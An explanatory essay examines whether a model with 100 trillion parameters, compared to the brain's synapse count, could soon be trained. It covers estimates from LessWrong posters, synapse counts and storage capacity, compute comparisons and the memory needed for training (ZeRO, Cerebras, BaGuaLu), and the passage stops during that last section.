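# Whether a brain-sized AI model could be trained soon enough to matter for near-term AGI timelines

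## The claim and the quantities behind it

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions at which one nerve cell acts on another. The neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers. A synapse also has a strength, which experience changes, so people usually compare a network's size with a brain's by counting parameters against synapses. By that measure, a model with 100 trillion parameters is the size of a human brain.

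As far as outsiders can tell, known models are much smaller than a brain-sized model would be. AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models. The blogger Goedecke puts the largest at a couple of trillion parameters and warns that such figures are mostly guesses. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates "multiple trillions" for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, two flagship models of late 2025. A brain-sized model would be tens of times larger than one with two or three trillion parameters.

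The biggest computing clusters have enough memory to hold 100 trillion parameters, so some people infer that a brain-sized model is near. A few also expect such a model to bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

### Darklight's estimate

In 2024, a former machine-learning scientist who posts as Darklight on LessWrong, a forum whose members often write about the future of AI, published a compact version of the memory argument. It appeared in *Darklight's Shortform* (2021), a running page of brief notes he started in February 2021.

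He began with 100 trillion synapses and worked out how many GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI models, could hold one parameter for each. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Darklight stored every parameter as a 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes, so one chip could hold about 20 billion of them. He estimated that one copy of the model would need "maybe" 10,000 chips, then multiplied by ten to get 100,000, allowing for inefficiencies and for the data that must sit in memory alongside the model.

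Companies were installing chips in those numbers. Darklight pointed to purchases by Microsoft and Meta, and to the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's xAI had recently brought online in Memphis. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, September 2024) reported that the leading training clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs and that companies were working on clusters of more than 300,000 for 2025.

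Darklight concluded only that companies were "nearly at the point" of being able to train a brain-sized model "in terms of memory". He said training would also take a great deal of computing time, but he had not calculated how much, so he did not know whether such training was feasible.

His arithmetic contains a harmless error. At 4 bytes each, 100 trillion parameters take up 400 terabytes (TB), which would fit on 5,000 chips with 80 GB each, half the number he gave. His number therefore leaves spare memory. Ten thousand H100s provide 8 bytes for each parameter of a brain-sized model, and 100,000 provide 80 bytes.

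He also remarked that the brain connects its neurons sparsely, which he considered more efficient than an ordinary network's linking of every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the layer before. This does not change the memory figure, because each parameter already represents one connection, and 100 trillion parameters take up the same space however densely they link the neurons. The remark is relevant to how much a single parameter can do compared with a single synapse.

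### Nesov's corrections

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied to Darklight with several corrections, one of which was that developers typically train in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. Liu, in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, likewise treats 16 bits as the usual minimum during training and calculates that a trillion parameters take 2 TB. A brain-sized model would take 200 TB, or the memory of 2,500 H100s.

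During training, however, the chips must also hold each parameter's gradient, a number that indicates which way and how strongly to adjust the parameter. Gradients in the same 16-bit format add another 200 TB, which brings the total back to 5,000 H100s. The optimizer, the routine that applies the adjustments, also keeps running averages for every parameter, and these raise the total further. The model needs less memory once training is over. Nesov noted that a model running on 8-bit numbers performs almost identically to one at full precision, which would cut a brain-sized model to 100 TB.

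Newer chips also hold more, so Darklight if anything understated his case on memory. Nesov listed 140 GB for Nvidia's H200 and 192 GB for both its B200 and AMD's MI300X. The 400 TB of parameters and gradients would fit on about 2,100 chips with 192 GB each. Nesov also repeated talk that Microsoft would have 500,000 B200s the following year. If so, that system would have had 96,000 TB of memory, or nearly 1,000 bytes for each parameter of a brain-sized model.

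The two also disagreed about energy. Darklight observed that a brain uses barely 20 watts while a single H100 draws 700, and he expected a brain-sized model to be many orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain. Nesov objected that this compares one brain with a machine that serves many users at once, and much faster than a person thinks. He argued that if the chips were slowed to human speed and their power divided among all the conversations they handle, a GPT-4-class model would use about 1 to 2 watts. For a model of 30 trillion parameters, he guessed 30 to 60 watts. The same proportion would put 100 trillion parameters at 100 to 200 watts, or five to ten times the brain's consumption. This figure extrapolates from a rough guess and covers only running a finished model, but it removes most of the gap Darklight saw, even though Nesov put an H100's draw at 1,200 to 1,400 watts with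 the rest of the data center included.

### The argument in six premises

To get from Darklight's estimate to a claim about AGI, one has to assume a good deal that he did not assert. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. (Some estimates run up to ten times higher.)
2. One synapse is worth about one parameter.
3. Companies have enough memory, or soon will, to hold a model with 100 trillion parameters while they train it.
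4. If a model fits in memory, companies can also train it in an acceptable time, at an acceptable cost and with data that exist.
5. Once trained, a model of that size would perform at or near the human level.
6. It would arrive within the period in which near-term forecasts place AGI.

In his post, Darklight argued for the premise about memory and assumed the two about synapses. He suspended judgment on training time. He did not argue there that the finished model would match a person or arrive by any particular date.

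In another comment, Darklight did offer a reason to think that size might matter for ability. He compared a human life with the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A life of 70 years lasts about 2.2 billion seconds. If one second of experience counts as one piece of training data, a person has about 45,000 synapses for every piece. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, by his figures, 500 billion pieces of text, or nearly three pieces for every parameter. He suggested that people can remember an event after living through it once because they have capacity to spare, while GPT-3 has to be trained on a fact many times because it has to compress its training data. If so, making a model larger might be enough to let it learn from fewer examples.

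Darklight called these equivalences very crude. The one between a second and a piece of text is the weaker of the two, since a second of sight and sound may carry far more information than a word. He also left open the main question of whether today's models learn inefficiently because they are too small or because their learning algorithms are worse than the brain's. If size is the cause, a brain-sized model should come closer to human learning, but if the algorithms are the cause, most of the gap could remain even at 100 trillion parameters.

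Even if one of the argument's premises is false, AGI could still be near. If one parameter is equivalent to ten synapses, 100 trillion parameters is too high a target, and a model that matches the brain is closer than the argument implies. If training a model that large costs too much, nobody will build it, but AGI might still come from a smaller one.

### From model size to computing time

The calculation that Darklight did not do starts with tokens, the units of text or other data that a model reads and writes. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model processes trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it.

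Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter it uses by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. It then works backwards through its layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. The sum is a rule of thumb for the whole of pretraining:

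training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Training a small model with a billion parameters, all used for every token, on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, can perform about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second in BF16, and in practice a training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, one A100 would train the model in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

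Nesov did the same calculation for GPT-4 in his reply to Darklight, who had written that OpenAI trained the model on about 10,000 A100s. Nesov had found a figure of 20,000, but he checked whether the lower number was possible. Using the rumored total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, he found that 10,000 chips at 40% of their top speed would need six months, which is long but plausible.

The rule counts only the parameters used per token. A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits large parts of its network into blocks ("experts"), and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. The sparsity ratio is total parameters divided by active parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion total parameters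 and 37 billion active ones, a ratio of about 18x. Training it takes about 2.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, compared with 4 × 10^12 for a dense model of the same total size.

Activating only some experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use any of them and the system has to keep them all available. Memory therefore depends on total parameters, while training compute depends on active ones. Darklight's 100 trillion is a count of total parameters, which is what "brain-sized" ordinarily means. If such a model were dense, each training token would require 6 × 10^14 FLOP. With a tenth of its parameters active, which is Goedecke's guess for the largest current models, each token would require 6 × 10^13. People who agree that a brain-sized model is coming can therefore still differ by a factor of ten or more on how much compute it needs.

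The sparser model might not be as capable as a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Nesov assumed that a mixture-of-experts model needs less compute than a dense one for similar ability. He thought the rumored 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4 was reasonable if GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. His evidence was Meta's dense Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and which he judged about as smart as GPT-4. This comparison of training compute does not show that a model with 100 trillion total parameters and 10 trillion active ones would be as capable as a dense model with 100 trillion.

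The rule also explains why memory is the easier condition to meet. A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the memory, but training it takes a hundred times the compute if its developers also use ten times the data. That is roughly what they would do to get the lowest prediction error from a given amount of compute (the "compute-optimal" split). A cluster can therefore have enough memory for a model long before it can train that model in a reasonable time.

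### Two senses of "soon enough to matter"

A brain-sized model could matter for AGI timelines simply by arriving before a forecast date for AGI. Checking this requires a date for the model and a date from a forecast. The answer depends on which forecast is used, because published dates for AGI are decades apart and forecasters do not all define AGI the same way.

A brain-sized model could also matter by giving people a reason to change their forecasts, which is a harder test to meet. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2035 because she has extended the trend in what AI systems can do. Models grew larger while that trend was forming, so her forecast already allows for further growth. If she learns that a company will train a brain-sized model in 2030, she has no reason to change her date unless 2030 is earlier or later than the trend led her to expect. But a forecaster who expects AGI as soon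 as models reach the size of the brain would push his date back a year for each year the model is delayed.

The arrival date of a brain-sized model affects an AGI forecast differently depending on whether the forecaster thinks brain size is sufficient or necessary for AGI. Someone who thinks it is sufficient, given proper training, should treat that date as the latest for AGI, since a smaller model might get there first. If they think it is necessary, they should treat the date as the earliest, and a long delay would push their forecast back. Forecasters who believe neither learn little from the date.

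## How many parameters would match a human brain

The first two premises are that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that one synapse is equivalent to about one parameter. The synapse count is roughly right, though probably a little low. The number of parameters per synapse is far less certain. The equivalent model has anywhere from tens of billions of parameters to a quadrillion (10^15) or more, depending on which property of the brain one tries to match.

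### Counting neurons and synapses

Nobody has counted every cell in a human brain. Researchers count samples and scale up.

The best-known figure for the number of neurons in the human brain, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. They used a method called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this*, a comparison of 27 species, describes how it works. Researchers break up preserved brain tissue in a detergent solution, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei intact in a known volume of liquid. They then count the nuclei in small samples and use a stain to tell neurons from other cells.

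The figure comes from only four brains, all from men, as Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the male average runs from 73 to 99 billion neurons. He found one other whole-brain count, from five women aged 71 to 84, and calculated an average of 61 to 73 billion from it. Both teams used the same method, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, which reports microscope counts in intact tissue, partly supports Azevedo's numbers, which fall within the normal range outside the cerebellum.

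The disagreement has little effect on the synapse count, because neurons differ enormously in how many synapses they have. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which has only a tenth of the brain's mass, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. Most of them are granule cells, which have just a handful of synapses each, according to *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000.

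The best synapse counts cover the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in five young men, with a standard deviation of 17%. The researchers estimated the volume of each man's neocortex, counted the synapses in small blocks of it under an electron microscope, and multiplied density by volume. Human brains reach a laboratory some time after death, so the researchers also tested the effect of delay on the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs. A two-day delay lowered the density by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), by Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, gives a total of about 150 trillion.

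The neocortex alone therefore has more than 100 trillion synapses. AI Impacts found no convincing counts for the rest of the brain, so it guessed from the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80%) and energy use (44%). The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapse count is proportional to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use. Starting from 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, this gives 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain.

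Published synapse counts nevertheless run up to 10^15, partly because of a mistake. In 2015, Wikipedia gave the brain 100 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 700 trillion synapses. AI Impacts traced the 7,000 to a paper that applied it only to the 20 billion neurons of the neocortex, which comes to 140 trillion. The same passage gave 10^15 synapses for a three-year-old child, falling to 100 to 500 trillion in adults. Some researchers cite one total and use another. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the adult brain 10^15 synapses, but its simulation of a whole human brain has 47.8 trillion, with 1,000 inputs for each neuron in the cortex and 100 for each one in the cerebellum.

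The measurements in adults fit a total of 150 to 320 trillion synapses better than they fit 10^15. At one parameter per synapse, matching the brain would take a model up to about three times the size of one with 100 trillion parameters. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty over how many parameters correspond to one synapse.

### What a synapse can store

A synapse that can reliably take 2 different strengths can hold 1 bit of information. Each doubling of the number of strengths adds one bit, so a synapse with 32 possible strengths can hold 5 bits.

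Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured the sizes of synapses, which correlate closely with their strengths, to find out how many different strengths a synapse can have. They used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometer block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. They then looked for pairs of synapses that joined the same axon, the fiber that carries one neuron's output, to the same dendrite, a branch on which another neuron receives input. The two synapses in such a pair have had the same signals on both sides. If experience sets a synapse's strength, they should have grown to the same size, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

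The block contained ten usable pairs, and the researchers added seven from two other animals. They measured the head of each spine, the small knob on the dendrite where the synapse sits. Head volumes typically varied by only about 8% within a pair but ranged 60-fold across all the spines. With 8% noise, about 26 sizes fit into that range if neighboring sizes must be distinguishable 69% of the time, which is enough to store 4.7 bits. Raising the threshold to 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

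Bartol and colleagues regarded this as a minimum. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* examines the possibility that the brain also stores information in where it grows synapses, which would raise the estimate. A synapse that could have formed on any of 1,000 neurons holds up to about 10 bits in its location alone. But the estimate could also be too high, because a synapse with 26 possible sizes holds the full 4.7 bits only if all the sizes are equally common, and in the rat tissue their distribution was highly skewed. The sample was also tiny and came from one part of one species' brain.

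Researchers can measure a language model's storage more directly. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorize it. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold 470 trillion bits, or about 59 TB. Dividing by 3.6 gives the size of a model with the same capacity:

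100 trillion synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 3.6 bits per parameter ≈ 130 trillion parameters

With AI Impacts' higher synapse counts, the result would be about 235 to 420 trillion.

The two measurements that suggest one parameter per synapse are of different things. An observer with an electron microscope could read 4.7 bits off a synapse, whereas researchers could recover 3.6 bits per parameter from a working model's behavior. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number has a nominal capacity of 16 bits, so less than a quarter of that capacity was usable. If synapses lost the same share, each would store about 1 bit, and the brain would match a model with about 30 trillion parameters.

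The usable share for synapses is unknown, and theory doesn't settle it. A synapse with a limited number of strengths has to overwrite old memories as new ones arrive. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that with about as many synapses per neuron as real brains have, such synapses could store about as much as synapses with unlimited, continuous strengths.

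Synapses are also less reliable than parameters. A parameter has the same effect every time a model uses it, but a synapse often fails to pass on a signal. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse responds to one signal in ten, it has to average over about 1,300 signals to settle on its size with 8% precision, which takes 22 minutes at one signal per second. A synapse may therefore contribute much less than its 4.7 bits to a single quick computation.

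The conversion supports one parameter per synapse to within perhaps a factor of ten. It can't support the difference between 100 and 130 trillion.

### The case for a much smaller model

Everything above concerns how much the brain could store. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) initially estimated that it actually stores at most about 10 GB, which is roughly 100 billion bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

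He estimated that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He guessed that developers could compress GPT-3 to 100 GB, and that it would still contain 100 times more of this knowledge than any person has. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 GB, and the whole cortex, at ten times the size, would hold 10 GB. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB, and that even this rate seemed rather high to him. He expected the objection that the remaining information lies in sight, hearing and movement, but replied that AI models already handle each of those tasks at least decently, and that he thought all of them would compress to less than 1 GB.

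At 3.6 bits per parameter, 100 billion bits would fit into 28 billion parameters, about a sixth of what GPT-3 had in 2020.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit tenfold after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone would take up about 3 GB, and possibly much more. He no longer felt comfortable with a limit below 100 GB, or about a trillion bits, which would fit into roughly 280 billion parameters. Developers have passed that size too, since Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion.

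If Byrnes is right, the brain uses at least a hundred synapses for every bit it stores. He suggested this is because synapses do calculations as well as hold information. For example, an AI system that looks for edges in a picture can apply the same few parameters to every part of the image, but the visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches that each handle a different part of the scene, and each patch probably has to learn to detect edges separately. More generally, if the brain needs one piece of information in 1,000 different calculations, it might need 1,000 synapses to hold it.

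One commenter replied that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion about how much information a person needs for language, because by starting from GPT-3 he took for granted that a language model of that era already stored all of it. Byrnes responded by asking what the hundreds or thousands of missing gigabytes would contain. That question is fair, but it concerns only knowledge, and a brain also has to learn.

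Byrnes later came to see this as a gap in his argument, and wrote in the 2024 correction that he had been careless about the difference between useful information and the capacity to store it. He now thought that spare capacity may help a brain learn by letting it keep track of a vast number of tentative guesses about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would also explain why developers get better results from training a large model and then compressing it than from training a small one from the start. If so, 280 billion parameters might be enough to hold what an adult knows, but a model that learned as a person does would have to be far larger during training. This considerably weakens the case for the smaller figure, because the argument about brain-sized models is about training them.

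Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, objected instead that compact storage is slow to use. He thought the brain runs a larger, sparser version of the circuit that a language model runs in compressed form, using extra synapses to reduce computation. Byrnes tested this by comparing GPT-3 with the tenth of the cortex that does similar work. He estimated that this part of the brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 FLOP during a 0.3-second thought, while one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11. On these estimates, the brain uses ten times as much computation as GPT-3, whereas Cannell's theory implies that it should use less.

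However, Byrnes's figure for GPT-3 looks too low. At 6 FLOP per parameter, a forward and backward pass through 175 billion parameters takes about 10^12 FLOP, which reduces the gap to a factor of three. Cannell thought the two were equal within the margin of error, and these estimates are too rough to show whether Byrnes or Cannell is right.

### The case for a much larger model

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, suggest that 100 trillion parameters may be far too few. They are physicists and engineers who propose building trained networks permanently into hardware, such as patterned glass that processes light, so that much larger models could run cheaply. They use a "biology counting argument" to explain why such models would be useful. It starts from the usual estimate of 100 trillion synapses and adds that the brain's neurons behave in much more complex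 ways than the simple units of an artificial network. Human-level intelligence might therefore require 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21.

They spend a single paragraph on this, derive none of the three numbers and say they do not claim to know whether future AI will need such large models. For 10^15 parameters to match the brain's 100 trillion synapses, each synapse would have to be equivalent to ten parameters. This is conceivable, because a synapse's effect changes over both short and long periods, and dendrites may combine their inputs in more complex ways than simple addition. For 10^18, each synapse would have to be equivalent to 10,000 parameters, and for 10^21, ten million.

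If a neuron's complexity belongs to the cell as a whole, it adds to the parameter count instead of multiplying it. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had 1,000 adjustable settings besides its synapses, those settings would add 86 trillion parameters, not quite doubling the original 100 trillion. Parameters are also only the numbers that training changes. If all neurons of one type work the same way, a programmer can describe the mechanism once instead of storing it for every cell.

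A model may not need to copy the brain's mechanism. Byrnes gave the example of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers directly or simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes vastly more work. He pointed to one account of neurons in the cortex in which the elaborate electrical activity in their dendrites amounts to a few logical ANDs and ORs, though he suspected that the activity also does other things.

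Wright and colleagues also mention glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, as a source of complexity. AI Impacts gives glial cells less weight because their signals take seconds or longer, much slower than those of neurons.

None of this rules out 10^15 parameters, which is only ten times the usual figure. The two larger figures would need an explanation of what the extra parameters do, which Wright and colleagues don't give.

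### Total parameters, active parameters and operations per second

A brain does not use all its synapses at once, so one can compare it with a model by the number of connections each stores, the number each uses at a given moment, or the number of operations each performs per second. A mixture-of-experts model uses fewer of its parameters for each token than a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

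Two of these comparisons require a speed, so the table uses about 5.6 tokens per second, the pace of someone reading 250 words a minute, for the brain and both models. It also assumes that the mixture-of-experts model has a sparsity ratio of 10x.

| | Human brain | Dense model, 100 trillion parameters | Mixture-of-experts model, 100 trillion total, 10 trillion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections stored | 100 to 320 trillion synapses | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
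| Connections used per token | 2 to 18 trillion | 100 trillion | 10 trillion |
| FLOP per second | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^14 |

The two models have equal storage capacity, which is the comparison behind the premise that a synapse is worth a parameter. This equality assumes that a parameter in a mixture-of-experts model stores as much as one in a dense model. Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter came from small dense models and may not apply to mixture-of-experts models.

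The brain's figures in the other two rows start from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He assumed that the average synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Spikes are the electrical pulses neurons use to signal each other. At that rate, the synapses in a brain with 100 trillion of them would receive 10 to 100 trillion signals per second, or 2 to 18 trillion in the time it takes to read one token.

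The dense model is much more active than that, while the mixture-of-experts model's 10 trillion falls within the brain's range. By this measure, the brain's sparsity ratio is roughly 6x to 56x, a range that also includes DeepSeek-V3.1's 18x. Everyday experience also suggests that most of what a person knows is unused at any moment. Byrnes gave the example of someone who doesn't notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched its whole memory with every thought, people wouldn't need such reminders.

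The resemblance between brains and mixture-of-experts models is loose, though. A mixture-of-experts model switches large blocks of parameters on and off together, while neurons fire individually. A silent synapse may also convey information to the receiving neuron. The ratio also depends on the time window chosen. Over a full second, the brain would use ten to a hundred trillion connections, and at the top of that range it would look like a dense model.

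To convert spikes to operations, Carlsmith allowed for up to 10^15 synapses and counted 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, which gave 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. Byrnes considered 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper limit. He thought the estimate of 10^15 synapses was poorly supported, partly because it assumed that all neurons have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex, and he considered 1 FLOP per spike sufficient.

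At reading pace and 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, the dense model performs close to Carlsmith's best guess of operations per second, and the mixture-of-experts model close to Byrnes's limit. Neither match is strong evidence, because Carlsmith's full range would fit any model with between 0.9 trillion and 9,000 trillion active parameters at that pace. The matches also depend on the pace chosen, since a model that reads ten times faster performs ten times as many operations per second but stores no more.

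For the same reason, Carlsmith treated memory as a separate requirement. He cited the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 TB to store the strengths of all its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the connections at every time step.

The brain's wiring is sparse, as Darklight remarked. Cannell estimates that at most a tenth of the possible local connections in the cortex exist, so copying the brain's wiring into a fully connected network would take 10^15 parameters, most of them set to zero. Running that network at 100 steps per second would take about 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. A useful model may need fewer parameters, because it doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring. A synapse count includes only the connections that exist, so 100 trillion parameters is a more natural match for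 a sparse model than for a dense one.

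## Memory needed to train such a model

The parameters and gradients of a brain-sized model take up 400 TB in a 16-bit format. The optimizer's values take up about another 1,200 TB, for a total of 1.6 petabytes (PB). These figures count total parameters.

### What training stores for each parameter

The usual breakdown comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) in *ZeRO*, a paper on fitting larger models onto existing chips. They assumed mixed-precision training, in which the chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keep 32-bit copies of the values that need more accuracy. They also assumed the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. One is of the gradient, which smooths out noise between batches of data. The other is of the gradient's square, and Adam uses it to set how far each parameter moves.

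| Stored value | Bytes per parameter | For 100 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 200 TB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 200 TB |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 | 400 TB |
| Average of the gradient | 4 | 400 TB |
| Average of the squared gradient | 4 | 400 TB |
| Total | 16 | 1,600 TB |

Training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight because a single adjustment is often too small to change a 16-bit number and would be lost in rounding.

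Together these values make up the training state, which can make a model hard to train even if it is easy to store. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 3 GB at 16 bits each. Its training state takes up 24 GB, and the training state and working data together would not fit on a chip with 32 GB of memory.

The figure of 16 bytes per parameter varies with the method. A follow-up paper, *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021), gives 20 bytes because it includes a 32-bit copy of each gradient. At that rate, a brain-sized model would need 2 PB.

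Lower precision reduces the total. Doing the arithmetic with 8-bit weights saves only one of the 16 bytes per parameter if the optimizer still keeps its 32-bit values. Storing the optimizer's two running averages in 16 bits saves another four, which leaves 11 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 PB for a brain-sized model.

### Splitting the training state across chips

The simplest way to train on many chips is to give each one a full copy of the training state and a different share of the data. After each step the chips average their gradients, so the copies stay identical. This wastes a lot of memory. If 64 chips train a model with 7.5 billion parameters, each holds the same 120 GB.

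ZeRO removes the duplicates in three stages. In the first, each of the 64 chips keeps the optimizer's values for only a 64th of the parameters and updates only those, which cuts the memory per chip to 31 GB. Splitting the gradients the same way cuts it to 17 GB, and splitting the weights as well cuts it to 1.9 GB. Every chip still needs all the weights during each step, so the chip that stores a layer's weights sends them to the others just before they process that layer, and the others discard them afterwards.

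The first two stages require no more communication between chips than ordinary training, and all three together require 1.5 times as much. With all three, the memory needed per chip falls in proportion to the number of chips, so the training state of a model of any size will fit if there are enough chips.

Developers can also divide the calculation itself, either by splitting each layer across several chips or by giving different layers to different chips. Splitting each layer works well only when the links between chips are very fast. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a model with 40 billion parameters across two servers, the chips ran at less than 5% of their top speed.

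### A brain-sized model on current hardware

A brain-sized model's training state would take up 1.6 PB, which would fill 20,000 H100s at 80 GB each. Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 newer chips and has about 14 TB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted beside each chip. The training state would fill about 115 of these racks, or about 8,300 chips. Darklight's first figure of 10,000 H100s was half the number needed, and his allowance of 100,000 was five times the number needed.

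The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces and that the backward pass uses to calculate gradients. Storing all of them would take an enormous amount of memory, so developers usually keep one set per layer and recompute the rest when needed, which adds about a third to the computation. *ZeRO-Infinity* estimates that a dense model with 101 trillion parameters in 315 layers would need about 3.4 TB to keep one set per layer for 32 passages of 1,024 tokens. That is roughly 100 megabytes per token, so a cluster with a million tokens in progress at once would need about 100 TB. This is only 6% of the training state, and developers can reduce it by processing fewer tokens at a time.

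Some memory is also wasted. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training runs fail with more than 30% of the memory still free, because the free space was in pieces too small to use. A careful developer would want well over 20,000 H100s, but even 40,000 is less than half of what the leading clusters had in 2024.

A one-gigawatt data center could run about 5,600 GB200 racks, if each needs roughly 180 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Those racks would have about 78 PB of HBM. A brain-sized model's training state would take up 2% of that memory, and the whole site could hold the training state of a model with nearly 5 quadrillion parameters.

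Today's leading models probably have a few trillion parameters, about a thousandth of that. Developers are clearly not making their models as large as memory allows, so something else must be holding them back. Total cluster memory stopped being the limit some time ago, and the fact that a cluster could hold a brain-sized model says little about whether anyone could train one on it. (Memory matters more for serving users, when each copy of the model has to fit on a much smaller group of chips.)

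### Holding a model without training it

In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that ZeRO could fit a trillion-parameter model onto 1,024 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Each chip would hold 15.6 GB of training state in its 32 GB of memory. But they estimated that training could take more than a year, which they considered impractical. They therefore designed the first version of their software for models a tenth that size.

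Two years later, they showed that the training state doesn't have to fit in the chips' own memory. ZeRO-Infinity keeps it in the servers' ordinary memory and on their solid-state drives, and copies each piece to the chips shortly before they use it. Rajbhandari and colleagues used this method to run a model with 32 trillion parameters on 512 V100s. At 20 bytes per parameter, its training state was 640 TB, about 40 times the chips' total memory.

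Rajbhandari and colleagues measured how large a model the system could handle and how fast it ran, but they didn't train the model to completion. With 20 trillion parameters, each chip performed 34 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, training the model on 500 billion tokens, the amount Darklight gave for GPT-3, would take more than a century. In their conclusion, they wrote that chip memory no longer limited the size of models, but that training one with tens or hundreds of trillions of parameters in a reasonable time would still require "massive leaps in compute".

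In August 2021, Cerebras, a company that makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, announced "the world's first brain-scale AI solution." It said that one of its CS-2 machines, about the size of a dorm-room refrigerator, could support a model with 120 trillion parameters (Cerebras 2021). A separate memory unit would store the weights and send them to the chip one layer at a time. The chip would send back gradients, which the unit would use to update the weights.

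The largest version of this unit had 2.4 PB, or 20 bytes for each of the 120 trillion parameters. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, it combined ordinary memory with flash storage, but Cerebras hadn't disclosed the proportions. Cerebras claimed the capacity for a model of that size but named none that anyone had trained. A larger memory unit doesn't speed up the chip, but customers could get more speed by connecting up to 192 machines.

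BaGuaLu, a Chinese project from 2022, went further because its developers could use an entire supercomputer, a new Sunway machine with 96,000 nodes and almost 40 million processor cores. The Tom's Hardware article *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reported that Chinese scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, but The Decoder, another news site, described the gigantic models as still planned.

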